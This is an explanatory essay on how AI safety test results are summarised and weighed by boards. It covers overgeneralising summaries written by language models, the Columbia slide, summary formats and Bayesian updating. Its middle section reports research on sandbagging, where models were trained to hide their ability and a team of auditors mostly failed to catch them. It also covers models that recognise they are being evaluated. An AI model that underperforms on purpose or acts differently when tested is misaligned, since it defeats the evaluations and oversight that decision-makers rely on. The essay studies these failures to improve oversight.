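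A writer can reduce the problem by using the past tense. Participants as a whole rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, and very slightly higher on credibility. They also rated hedged versions as narrower, but somewhat less credible. One participant objected that "was effective" might suggest a treatment no longer works. That reading would be useful in a safety summary, since a result for version 2.1 may well not hold for version 2.2. "Version 2.1 refused 97% of the requests in the March test" is therefore a better sentence for a board than "the model refuses harmful requests", and it is only slightly longer.

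The study did not measure whether anyone's reading was correct, and none of the sentences it used concerned AI. It provides evidence that specialists and other readers interpret the same wording differently, but weaker evidence of how large that difference would be in a boardroom.

### Summaries written by language models

A company may now ask a language model to write the executive summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. It looked for three changes: a quantified result restated as a generic claim, a past-tense result restated in the present tense, and a finding turned into a recommendation.

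One of the articles reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group. It omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks, which are close medical equivalents of the version, test conditions and period of validity in a safety claim.

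Summaries by the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, had broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, whereas the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in the experts'. Press officers or salespeople might have done worse than the experts.

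Overall, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary. DeepSeek's rate on medical abstracts rose from 26% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. Using a setting that makes a model's output less random helped, cutting the odds by 76%.

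All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones on a related question, whether a rewritten text sounds as certain as the original. Five models, most of them small, summarised 500 academic abstracts. They changed how certain 15 to 25% of the claims sounded, and made claims sound more certain at least three times as often as less certain.

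Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When asked to rewrite single findings as newspaper reporting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of them and GPT-5.4 changed 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. Telling the five original models to preserve the meaning and certainty and to add nothing reduced their average rate of change from 64% to 42%, and left increases and decreases roughly balanced. That removes the bias on average, but a director reads one summary, and many of its sentences could still overstate or understate certainty.

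Repeated rewriting sometimes makes claims sound even more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. It is unclear which pattern a safety case would follow as it is rewritten into a board slide. The percentages are approximate because another language model judged the changes in certainty. That model matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, and Belem and colleagues did not check the model's judgements of whole summaries against human ones.

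Some of the newest models have the opposite fault. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra added far more unsupported qualifications than any other model and retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims. It did neither when asked only to polish the text. Claude Opus 5.5 added almost no unsupported qualifications when asked to prepare the text for peer review, but it added some when the prompt mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns.

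Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found most of its retractions justified. But of 60 added qualifications, mostly from the same model, both students judged 36 redundant and only 16 warranted. Four other students found the cautious versions harder to read. In a safety case summary, redundant qualifications could keep an overseer from noticing a caveat that should affect the decision.

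Liao and colleagues studied rewriting, not summarising, and neither they nor Belem and colleagues used a safety case. Still, the results make it hard to recommend a fixed correction, such as treating every machine-written summary as a little overconfident, because the direction of the error depends on the model and its instructions. It is better to have someone who knows the safety case compare each claim in the summary with the passage it came from.

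### The Columbia slide

A summary can mislead even when it includes the crucial fact. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage, and on 24 January they presented their analysis to managers in slides. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report examined one of the slides, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information.

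The engineers had used Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles protecting a shuttle from heat. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that Crater had predicted more damage than the tests produced. A manager could easily take it to mean that the tiles had a margin of safety.

The last lines of the slide gave the reason to doubt this. The flight was well outside the range of the test data. The engineers estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests, though later analysis put the ratio at about 400. Evidence that a model is conservative for very small pieces of foam offers little reassurance about a piece hundreds of times larger. Tufte proposed retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

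In safety-case terms, the engineers had stated the defeater but put it in the least prominent place, under a title that suggested the opposite. Their wording also made it harder to recognise, because they used "significant" and "significantly" five times on the slide to mean anything from a measurable effect in a test to damage that could kill the crew.

Later that morning, a manager shortened the finding further in an oral summary to the Mission Management Team, which had authority over the flight. The investigators concluded that managers focused on the claim that the foam posed no danger to the flight and paid too little attention to the uncertainties behind it.

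A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. The investigators found much wider failures in how NASA was run, and managers had already turned down the engineers' attempts to get images of the wing. People study this slide because a disaster followed, and nobody has counted the equally confusing slides that did no harm. The case is good evidence of how a warning can get lost between engineers and managers, but not of how often this happens.

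### What a shorter document makes easier

A full safety case does little for an overseer who doesn't finish reading it. Few directors will read all of Anthropic's Risk Report carefully, and those who try may remember the wrong parts. The card experiment by Bogucka and colleagues is the best evidence that a short format can help.

Each of the 235 participants wrote two emails, one based on the card for one system and the other based on the full report for a different system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system. The card listed risks beside the measures meant to reduce them, identified who would be affected, and included a code linking to the full report.

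| | Email quality out of 5: report | Email quality out of 5: card | Average time: report | Average time: card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Quality rose by at least one point on a five-point scale in every group. With the card, members of the public wrote better emails than the developers and compliance experts did with the report. All three groups also gave more arguments on average with the card.

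Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave high marks for a clear recommendation that was specific to the system and drew on its risks, benefits, data and safeguards. They did not score whether the recommendation was right, so a well-argued email in favour of a system that should have been rejected could earn full marks.

The report and the card also covered much the same content, though the report was longer. The experiment therefore tested plain wording and layout more than the loss of information. It suggests that a safety case summary could provide much of the benefit without dropping the conditions and doubts. But it provides no evidence that the board slide in the invented example would help anyone.

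Some participants were uneasy about the card's brevity. One developer "can't help but think there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which non-experts found a short description of an AI system easier to understand than a long one, but considered the system slightly less trustworthy. An overseer can reasonably be somewhat suspicious of a very short document, provided she can look up what it leaves out.

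### Tables, diagrams and plain text

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, with boxes for claims and evidence and arrows between them. Experiments on security risk assessments, a related kind of document, suggest that diagrams are a poor default for readers who need to find facts. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, reports two studies, with 69 and 83 participants, in which students saw the same security risks as tables or as diagrams. The students answered questions such as what worst harm a particular attacker could do to the confidentiality of data.

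The researchers measured recall (the share of correct items that a student found) and precision (the share of a student's answers that were correct).

| | Recall: tables | Recall: diagrams | Precision: tables | Precision: diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Second study | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Students using diagrams missed about 30% of the correct items, while those using tables missed about 12%. The difference in recall was large (about one standard deviation or more in each study), and the difference in precision was smaller. Low recall is a particular concern for an overseer looking for risks, because she is unlikely to ask about a risk she has overlooked. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, participants judged visual methods more effective than non-visual ones even though the two performed similarly, so a board's stated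 preference for diagrams is weak evidence that it understands them better.

The result does not seem limited to students. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* reports a follow-up with 61 professionals who had nine years of work experience on average. They also did best with tables, though adding text labels to the diagrams helped.

However, these tests were about finding information. An overseer also needs to see whether a claim follows from its evidence, and a diagram might be better at showing that a whole branch of an argument depends on a single test. Holloway, at NASA, found diagrams of safety arguments hard to use and suspected that other people who prefer words would too. In *Safety Case Notations*, he wrote out one small argument, that a control system is acceptably safe, in five ways: ordinary prose, prose with its claims and evidence labelled, an indented outline, a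 two-column proof like those in school geometry, and a notation resembling computer code.

The code version is unsuitable for most directors, but the outline looks promising. Each claim has its own line, with its context, justification and evidence on labelled lines below. If an author leaves out the conditions under which a claim holds, the missing line is easier to notice than a missing clause in a paragraph. Heavner and Holloway (2017) later proposed two more formats in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-Graphically-Inclined*, one structured like a monograph and the other a table.

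Holloway did not test his formats on readers, and he thought a fair experiment would be very hard to design. One reason is that a format can fail either by leaving readers unconvinced of a sound argument or by convincing them of a bad one. For a board deciding whether to release a dangerous model, the second failure is probably worse, so a persuasive format is not necessarily a good one.

Another approach is to give different readers different views of the same record, as the Evaluation Cards system does. Its research view for specialists lists the undocumented settings, while its plain-language summary view has the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary for each benchmark has three fixed fields: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for.

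Fixed fields make it harder for an author to drop a caveat without anyone noticing. The shared record also lets an official switch to the research view or ask a specialist to do so. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees were generally positive about the system, and one stressed how much time it saved. But when a summary gives a single "main caveat", much depends on the judgment of whoever chooses it.

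### What a one-page safety case must keep

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much information a summary removes matters less than whether the reader can recover it. They are writing about AI tools that summarise scientific literature, but the distinction is also useful for safety cases. A director can look up how a filter works if she needs to know, but she is unlikely to look up an expiry date or an untested kind of attack if nothing on the page suggests that it exists.

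Background, technical descriptions and most individual test results can therefore move to the full case. The page itself should keep anything that limits the conclusion or could reverse it. For the invented model, it might read:

> **Decision:** whether to release version 2.1 to the public, with the request filter on.
>
> **Claim:** version 2.1, with the filter on, refuses at least 90% of single-message requests for help with attacks on industrial control systems.
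>
> **Evidence:** in March, it refused 388 of 400 such requests, all in English. The developer's staff ran the test, and nobody outside the company has repeated it.
>
> **Not covered:** other kinds of cyberattack, other languages, later versions, and use without the filter.
>
> **Main doubt:** nobody tested attacks spread over several messages. The safety team has not estimated this risk, and the board is being asked to accept it.
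>
> **Expires:** 30 September, or when anyone changes the model or the filter.
>
> **Full argument:** safety case, section 3; test report, pages 4 to 9.

This takes up well under a page, so lack of space is a weak reason to use the slide instead. The directors can also see from it that the evidence supports a much narrower claim than "cyber risk: acceptable", and that they may be accepting a risk nobody has measured. They could still approve the release, or ask for a test with longer conversations first.

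No one has tested this layout on a board. A team that wants its model released has a reason to choose a mild "main doubt" and leave the serious one in section 3. The company could reduce this risk by having a reviewer from outside the team write the "main doubt" line.

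## How much a reported test result should change a reader's mind, and how much it does

To judge how much a pass should change their minds, readers most need to know how often the test would have caught a dangerous model. A summary can leave out this number even when it states its conditions and its main doubt.

### A single pass, worked through

Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hacking ability. The company runs a test that detects the ability 60% of the time when a model has it (its detection rate) and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when a model doesn't. The summary reports that the model passed.

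A dangerous model would pass 40% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. The director's prior odds that the model is dangerous are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 0.105, which is a probability of about 9.5%.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the dangerous ability and 800 would not. The test would pass 80 of the 200 and 760 of the 800. Of the 840 models that pass, 80 would have the ability, which is again 9.5%.

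If the test detects only 20% of dangerous models, 160 of the 200 pass. That means 160 of the 920 passing models are dangerous, so the director's estimate should fall only to about 17%.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 9.5% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.63 | 13.6% | 67% |
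| 20% | 0.84 | 17.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |

All five rows start from the director's estimate of 20% and assume a 5% false alarm rate. A summary could truthfully say "no dangerous capability found" after a pass in any row, so a reader needs the detection rate to judge how much evidence that statement provides. But even the test that misses four dangerous models in five should raise the director's estimate from 20% to 50% when it goes off, because harmless models rarely trigger it.

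The director doesn't need to know the rate exactly. If she thinks 60% and 20% are equally likely, she can use the average, 40%, and lower her estimate to 13.6%. The false alarm rate has less effect on her estimate after a pass, as long as it is fairly low. In the first example, raising it from 5% to 20% would make her estimate 11% instead of 9.5%.

Many safety tests look for harmful answers across hundreds of prompts, and their detection rate depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong the evidence from a clean result is. (Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures.) Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a better model to one in 2,000. If testers send 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, and see no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is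 0.77, meaning the worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce that result. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the tested model was the worse one should lower that only to about 16%.

The same 520 prompts are very informative about more common harms. If the two possible rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, and the reader's probability for the higher rate should fall from 20% to under 2%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, but the harms that worry boards most are probably rare ones. If the lower rate is half the higher one and the prompts are roughly independent, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below roughly one in 72,000.

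More skilled testing can be more informative. Kaur illustrates this with assumed, not measured, success rates for an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure has a ratio of only 0.67. A summary that reports only how often its red team breaks into unsafe models therefore omits a figure readers need, the success rate against safe models.

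### Why the detection rate is often unknown

A doctor can estimate how often a blood test misses a disease by trying it on patients whose diagnosis other methods have confirmed. AI evaluators seldom have a set of models that they know to be dangerous. They run the test on one new model to find out what it can do.

Part of the difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Evaluators may write better instructions, give the model tools or train it further on the task, but if they stop too early, a capable model will pass the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluator METR showing that, on some tasks where a model acts as an agent, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than changing the model version did. It concludes that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

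*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, because someone else may get more out of the model. It recommends publishing the result together with the elicitation conditions. Those conditions would help an expert guess the detection rate, but a board would still need the expert. Companies' policies are not very specific about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 75% for justifying its elicitation effort. That framework lists techniques and ties the effort to the resources of likely attackers, but it doesn't specify those resources or how much computing power the evaluators would use.

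When researchers lack known dangerous models to test, they can make some. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, is a study of "sandbagging", in which a model hides its true ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first had trained any of the models. In the first phase, after up to 160 hours of work, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly labelled all three normal models as underperforming. In a second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

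Training on one correct example of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model's ability had been hidden. This result is fairly useful to an overseer, who mainly needs to know what the model can do and can manage without knowing why it scored badly before.

Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators. The exercise was also deliberately hard, because the first team was trying to win, and models that learn to sandbag by accident might be easier or harder to catch. The result is good evidence that a capable team can fail to detect sandbagging, but the one-in-five score is too unreliable as a detection rate to use in Bayes' rule.

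A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could tell them apart well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A summary could easily have reported that the model passed the same tests.

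Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues of whether models comply with requests differently when they believe they are being observed. Only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1%. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' behaviour changes little when their output states outright that they are being tested. So a director shouldn't dismiss every pass because the model might have recognised the test. She can lower her estimate of the test's detection rate instead. Suppose a test would normally catch 60% of dangerous models, but she thinks one dangerous model in three would recognise it and hide its ability. The detection rate then falls to 40%, and a pass should lower her probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 13.6%.

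These estimates all involve judgement, but a company can still include a rough range in its summary and explain in a sentence where it came from. "We think this test would catch between a third and two-thirds of models with this ability" is a weak statement, but it lets a reader see that a pass should shift her view somewhat without settling the matter.

### How far people move in experiments

Even if people know the detection rate, they would probably not update as Bayes' rule requires. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how striking it looks, from its weight, which is how reliable it is and depends on things like sample size. They found that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight.

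A coin example shows why this is an error. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone wants to know whether that side is heads. Three heads in three tosses looks like much stronger evidence than ten heads in 17, but both results have three more heads than tails, so the likelihood ratio is the same, (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4. "Zero harmful answers" is similarly striking, but its weight depends on the number of prompts and the detection rate, and a summary often leaves both out.

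Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested a much wider range of evidence than earlier experiments. A computer picked one of two decks of cards, green or purple, with equal probability. Participants knew each deck's mix of diamonds and spades, and in the main task the share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other. The 500 participants saw one card from the chosen deck and gave the percentage chance that it came from each. If diamonds made up 70% of the green deck and 30% of the purple deck, seeing a diamond should have raised their estimate for green from 50% to 70%.

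On average, participants moved too far when the card was weak evidence and not far enough when it was strong. The switch came at about 64%, where a correct answer would have been a little under two to one in favour of one deck. They treated the very weakest cards as if they were about twice as informative as they were. A simple formula fits the results well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

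Here strength means the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Under the formula, a reader with this bias in the worked example would end at about 10.2% after a pass on the 60% test, where the right answer is 9.5%, and at 16.6% after a pass on the 20% test, where the right answer is 17.4%. Both errors are much smaller than the error from guessing the detection rate wrongly. After a pass on a very good test, with a likelihood ratio of one in 20, the reader would end at 3.2% instead of 1.2%. The experiment started everyone at 50%, so these figures are only a rough guide for a director who starts at 20%.

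In a separate task, participants could buy cards as evidence, paying 50 cents for one, $1.50 for two or $3 for three. They bought too many when the evidence was weak and too few when it was strong. A board could make the same mistake by asking for several more easy tests when one demanding test would be worth the money, though nobody has checked this with boards.

The pattern seems to persist when money is at stake. Augenblick and colleagues looked at more than five million transactions in a sports-betting market and more than four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved more than the news justified early on, when each day's news was a weak guide to the final outcome, and too little near the end, when news was highly informative. These prices combine many traders' beliefs and attitudes to risk, so they are weaker evidence about individuals than the card task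 is.

### Mock jurors and likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have tried telling people the likelihood ratio directly. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave students and online workers a summary of a theft trial in which an expert stated, in words or as a number, how strongly the evidence supported guilt. With either format, the 494 participants in the first experiment changed their minds far less than Bayes' rule required. They responded more to a ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450.

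*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers of this type and compared the stated ratio with the "effective" one, which is a participant's odds after the testimony divided by their odds before it. In almost every study, the effective ratio was on average smaller than the stated one, often by a huge margin. When the stated ratio was one million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten. The formula from the card experiment would predict about 650, although one million is well beyond the range it was tested on. Ordinary underreaction to strong evidence is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

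Some of the shortfall comes from how the researchers asked their questions. Participants who must answer with a whole percentage from 1 to 99 cannot show an effective ratio above 9,801, whatever they believe. Several studies also gave participants a ratio for whether a trace came from the defendant, but then asked them about guilt. A juror can accept that the defendant left a footprint and still think he had an innocent reason to be there.

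When the expert said that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt, participants in Martire and colleagues' experiments tended to become less confident that the accused was guilty, when they should have become more confident. In a later experiment by Martire's group, covered in the review, 64% of participants who saw only the verbal statement made this error, compared with 32% of those who also saw the full scale of verbal grades and 13% of those who saw a number. Brown University (2011) describes a similar effect outside the courtroom, in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought it less likely than people given no evidence.

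This could affect safety summaries, since a reviewer may honestly write that a test gives "limited support" to a claim. However, in Martire and colleagues' second experiment, with 411 participants, weak evidence moved people in the wrong direction only when it pointed towards guilt. A pass is closer to evidence of innocence, so directors might not take weak support for safety as a sign of danger. They might take a weak warning as reassurance, which would be worse. A board that read "there is limited evidence that the model can assist attackers" could be calmer than if the sentence had been missing.

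### Whether expertise or training removes the errors

In the card experiment, people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions. With practice over 12 rounds, participants steadily put less excess weight on weak cards, and their handling of strong cards improved very slightly. But a director doesn't get this kind of practice, because they don't see a dozen safety summaries in a row with the evidence strength printed on each.

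Explaining likelihood ratios to people has had disappointing results. Morrison and colleagues describe an experiment by Thompson and others (2025) in which participants watched a video of an expert giving a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Of those who also received an explanation of what the ratio meant, 7 of 232 (3.0%) updated correctly, compared with 2 of 272 (0.74%) of those who did not. These figures exclude people who began at even odds, because they could have reached the right answer by mistake.

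This mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In the worked example, a reader commits it if she learns that a dangerous model would pass 40% of the time and concludes that a model that passes has a 40% chance of being dangerous, when the correct figure is 9.5%. The explanation in the 2025 experiment did little to prevent this mistake either. The fallacy appeared in the answers of 13% of participants who received the explanation and 17% of those who did not.

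Professional experience helps more, at least with spotting the fallacy in writing. In a 1998 study by Taroni and Aitken, also in the review, participants judged statements from real court cases. Forensic medicine students accepted fallacious statements as correct 69% of the time, forensic science students 32% and criminal justice professionals 15%. The professionals may have differed from the students in other ways, and recognising a fallacious statement is easier than producing an accurate estimate. In Vivalt and Coville's study, however, the researchers did not do significantly better than the policymakers.

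Hiring a more numerate board member is therefore an unreliable fix. The safety team could more simply do the multiplication itself and print the result for several starting points, for instance "a reader who began at 20% should now be at about 10%, and one who began at 50% at about 30%". Forensic researchers have given mock jurors similar aids, charts that convert one probability into another, and the jurors still did not reliably reach correct answers, so a company that prints such figures should check that its directors understood them.

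### Discounting a company's favourable report

A reader who barely changes her mind after a reported pass may be allowing for the fact that the company wants her approval and chose what to show her. If so, her small update may not be the error it has seemed so far.

A pass can lose most of its value as evidence when the company chooses which result to report. Suppose the company ran five versions of the 60% test and reported one that the model passed. If the versions are independent, a dangerous model would fail all five only 8% of the time, so the company would have a pass to report 92% of the time. With a harmless model, it would almost always have one. The likelihood ratio is now 0.92, so the director should lower her probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 18.7%. Taking the report at face value would have lowered it to 9.5%. In practice, the five versions would probably miss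 some of the same dangerous models, which would make selection less damaging. If they all missed exactly the same ones, the extra versions would change nothing and 9.5% would be correct.

Discounting may also explain some of the juror results. A forensic laboratory that wrongly reports a match in one case out of ten cannot produce evidence with a ratio above ten, however rare the matching pattern is. Few laboratories are likely to be that unreliable, but a juror has no way of knowing whether a given one is. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, found that participants gave the same stated ratio more weight for DNA than for footwear marks, which suggests they were judging the method as well as the number. In the 2025 video experiment, people who thought more highly of the expert's testimony also tended to change their minds more.

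It can even be rational to become less confident in a claim after seeing evidence in its favour. Hahn and her co-authors analysed "damning with faint praise", as when a reference letter for a mathematician mentions only good handwriting. The letter counts against the candidate because a referee who knew of anything better would have included it. This inference depends on the referee knowing the candidate well, so the same remark from a stranger would mean very little.

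Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people reason like this. In their "Stick Contest", a judge decides whether five hidden sticks average more than five inches. A contestant sees all five, reveals one, and earns a reward if the judge says "longer". If this contestant reveals a six-inch stick, that stick is above five inches, but the contestant probably had nothing longer to show, so the average is probably below five.

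Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 participants which stick they expected a contestant to choose. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. After seeing weak evidence, these people moved against the contestant, to an average of 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The remaining third stayed at 50. The researchers did not assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

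A director can use the same reasoning. If a well-funded company supports its claim only with easy hacking exercises when harder ones are readily available, she might reasonably end up above 20%. This holds only if she is fairly sure that the company could have run the harder tests and would have reported a good result. A two-page summary may have left that result out for lack of room.

The contest made this kind of reasoning unusually easy, because the rules stated the contestant's motive and the number of sticks. People do worse when they have to notice that something is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player decided whether to disclose private information to another. The informed players tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated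 feedback. Overseers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a summary left out.

A reader who changes her mind only slightly when a company reports that its AI passed a safety test may be careful, or she may be insensitive to evidence. Her reactions to other reports would help to distinguish the two. If she is discounting correctly, she should change her mind much more when an independent evaluator chose the test in advance and promised to publish the result either way. She should also take an unfavourable result from the company nearly at face value, because the company had no reason to invent it. If she changes her mind by the same small amount in all these cases, she is ignoring useful evidence.

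Companies can reduce readers' need to discount reported results by listing every test they planned and ran, including those they abandoned, and stating who chose which results to report. The EU code's requirement for random samples of test inputs and outputs also helps, because a company cannot pick the flattering ones. In the five-version example, a director who learned that the model had passed one version and failed the other four should become much more worried than she was before the company tested anything.

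## Why restated evidence is counted more than once

A company can list every test it ran and still give a director the impression that it ran more. Suppose it gives a model the 60% hacking test from the worked example, and the model passes. The system card reports the pass, and the next risk report cites the system card. An outside auditor reads both and writes a letter saying that the evidence supports the company's conclusion. The board paper then lists the system card, the risk report and the auditor's letter as three reasons to believe that the model has no dangerous hacking ability.

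Every sentence in these four documents may be accurate, but there was only one test. A reader can see this only if she knows which original test each result comes from and who produced it. Repeating a result also takes much less work than repeating a test. Reuel and colleagues found that almost every public score they examined had been reported by only one party, so several documents that give the same score may well be citing a single measurement.

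### One test, three tests and overlapping tests

One pass on this test lowers the director's estimate of the danger from 20% to 9.5%. If the model had passed three such tests, each with an independent chance of catching a dangerous model, she would apply the likelihood ratio three times:

0.25 × 0.421 × 0.421 × 0.421 = 0.0187

These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.8%, but one pass reported three times should leave her at 9.5%. Once the model had passed in March, the risk report and the letter would have repeated the result whether or not the model was dangerous, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. A director who mistakes the three reports for three tests will think danger is about a fifth as likely as she should. If her board accepts risks of up to 5%, this mistake is enough to bring her estimate under the limit.

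People tend to underreact to evidence, but a reader with the average bias that Augenblick and colleagues measured in their card experiment would still reach about 2.3% after counting the pass three times.

Real tests often overlap without being identical. Two hacking tests by the same staff may use similar exercises and the same instructions to the model, so a dangerous model that passes one will often pass the other. Suppose the second test misses 80% of the dangerous models that the first one missed. Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, 80 of those pass the first test, and 64 of the 80 also pass the second. Of the 800 harmless models, 722 pass both tests if false alarms are independent. The director should therefore put the chance that a model passing both tests is dangerous at 64 in 786, or about 8%.

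| Passes reported | One test restated | Each test misses 80% of what earlier ones missed | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

Each test in the table could have a 60% detection rate on its own, so readers of a summary that gives only the detection rates cannot tell which column applies.

### Experiments on false consensus

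*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people take shared sources into account when judging agreement. Agreement is a true consensus when it comes from independent primary sources, and a false consensus when everyone relies on the same one. In the first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy. The true-consensus group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. The false-consensus group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

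The second group had heard from one expert on each side, as the baseline group had, so its ratings should have been similar. Instead they were 13 points higher on average, almost matching the 15-point rise for independent experts. Yousif and his co-authors then ran four more experiments of the same size. In one, the authors whom participants read were students who lacked the expertise to check the claims. In another, participants had to identify the sources before giving their ratings. In a third, they first said which kind of agreement they would find more believable. The last used a different kind of claim, that a bear had appeared at a high school.

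| Experiment | True consensus: points above baseline | False consensus: points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Sources identified before rating | 14 | 11 |
| People who had said independent sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Bear sighting | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, the difference between true and false consensus was not statistically significant. Even participants in the first experiment who identified every source correctly showed this pattern, so inattention does not explain it. The fourth row is less clear. It covers only the half of the participants who had preferred independent sources, about 80 people, and the six-point gap may mean that they discounted the repeated expert a little.

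Readers did much better with the bear sighting. When only one student claimed to have seen the bear, they largely understood that four articles about the claim still amounted to one sighting. A safety summary contains both observations and inferences. "The model passed the March test" reports an observation, whereas "the model has no dangerous hacking ability" is an inference from data, more like an economic forecast. Double counting may therefore be more likely when documents repeat the conclusion than when they repeat the test result, though nobody has tested this with safety documents.

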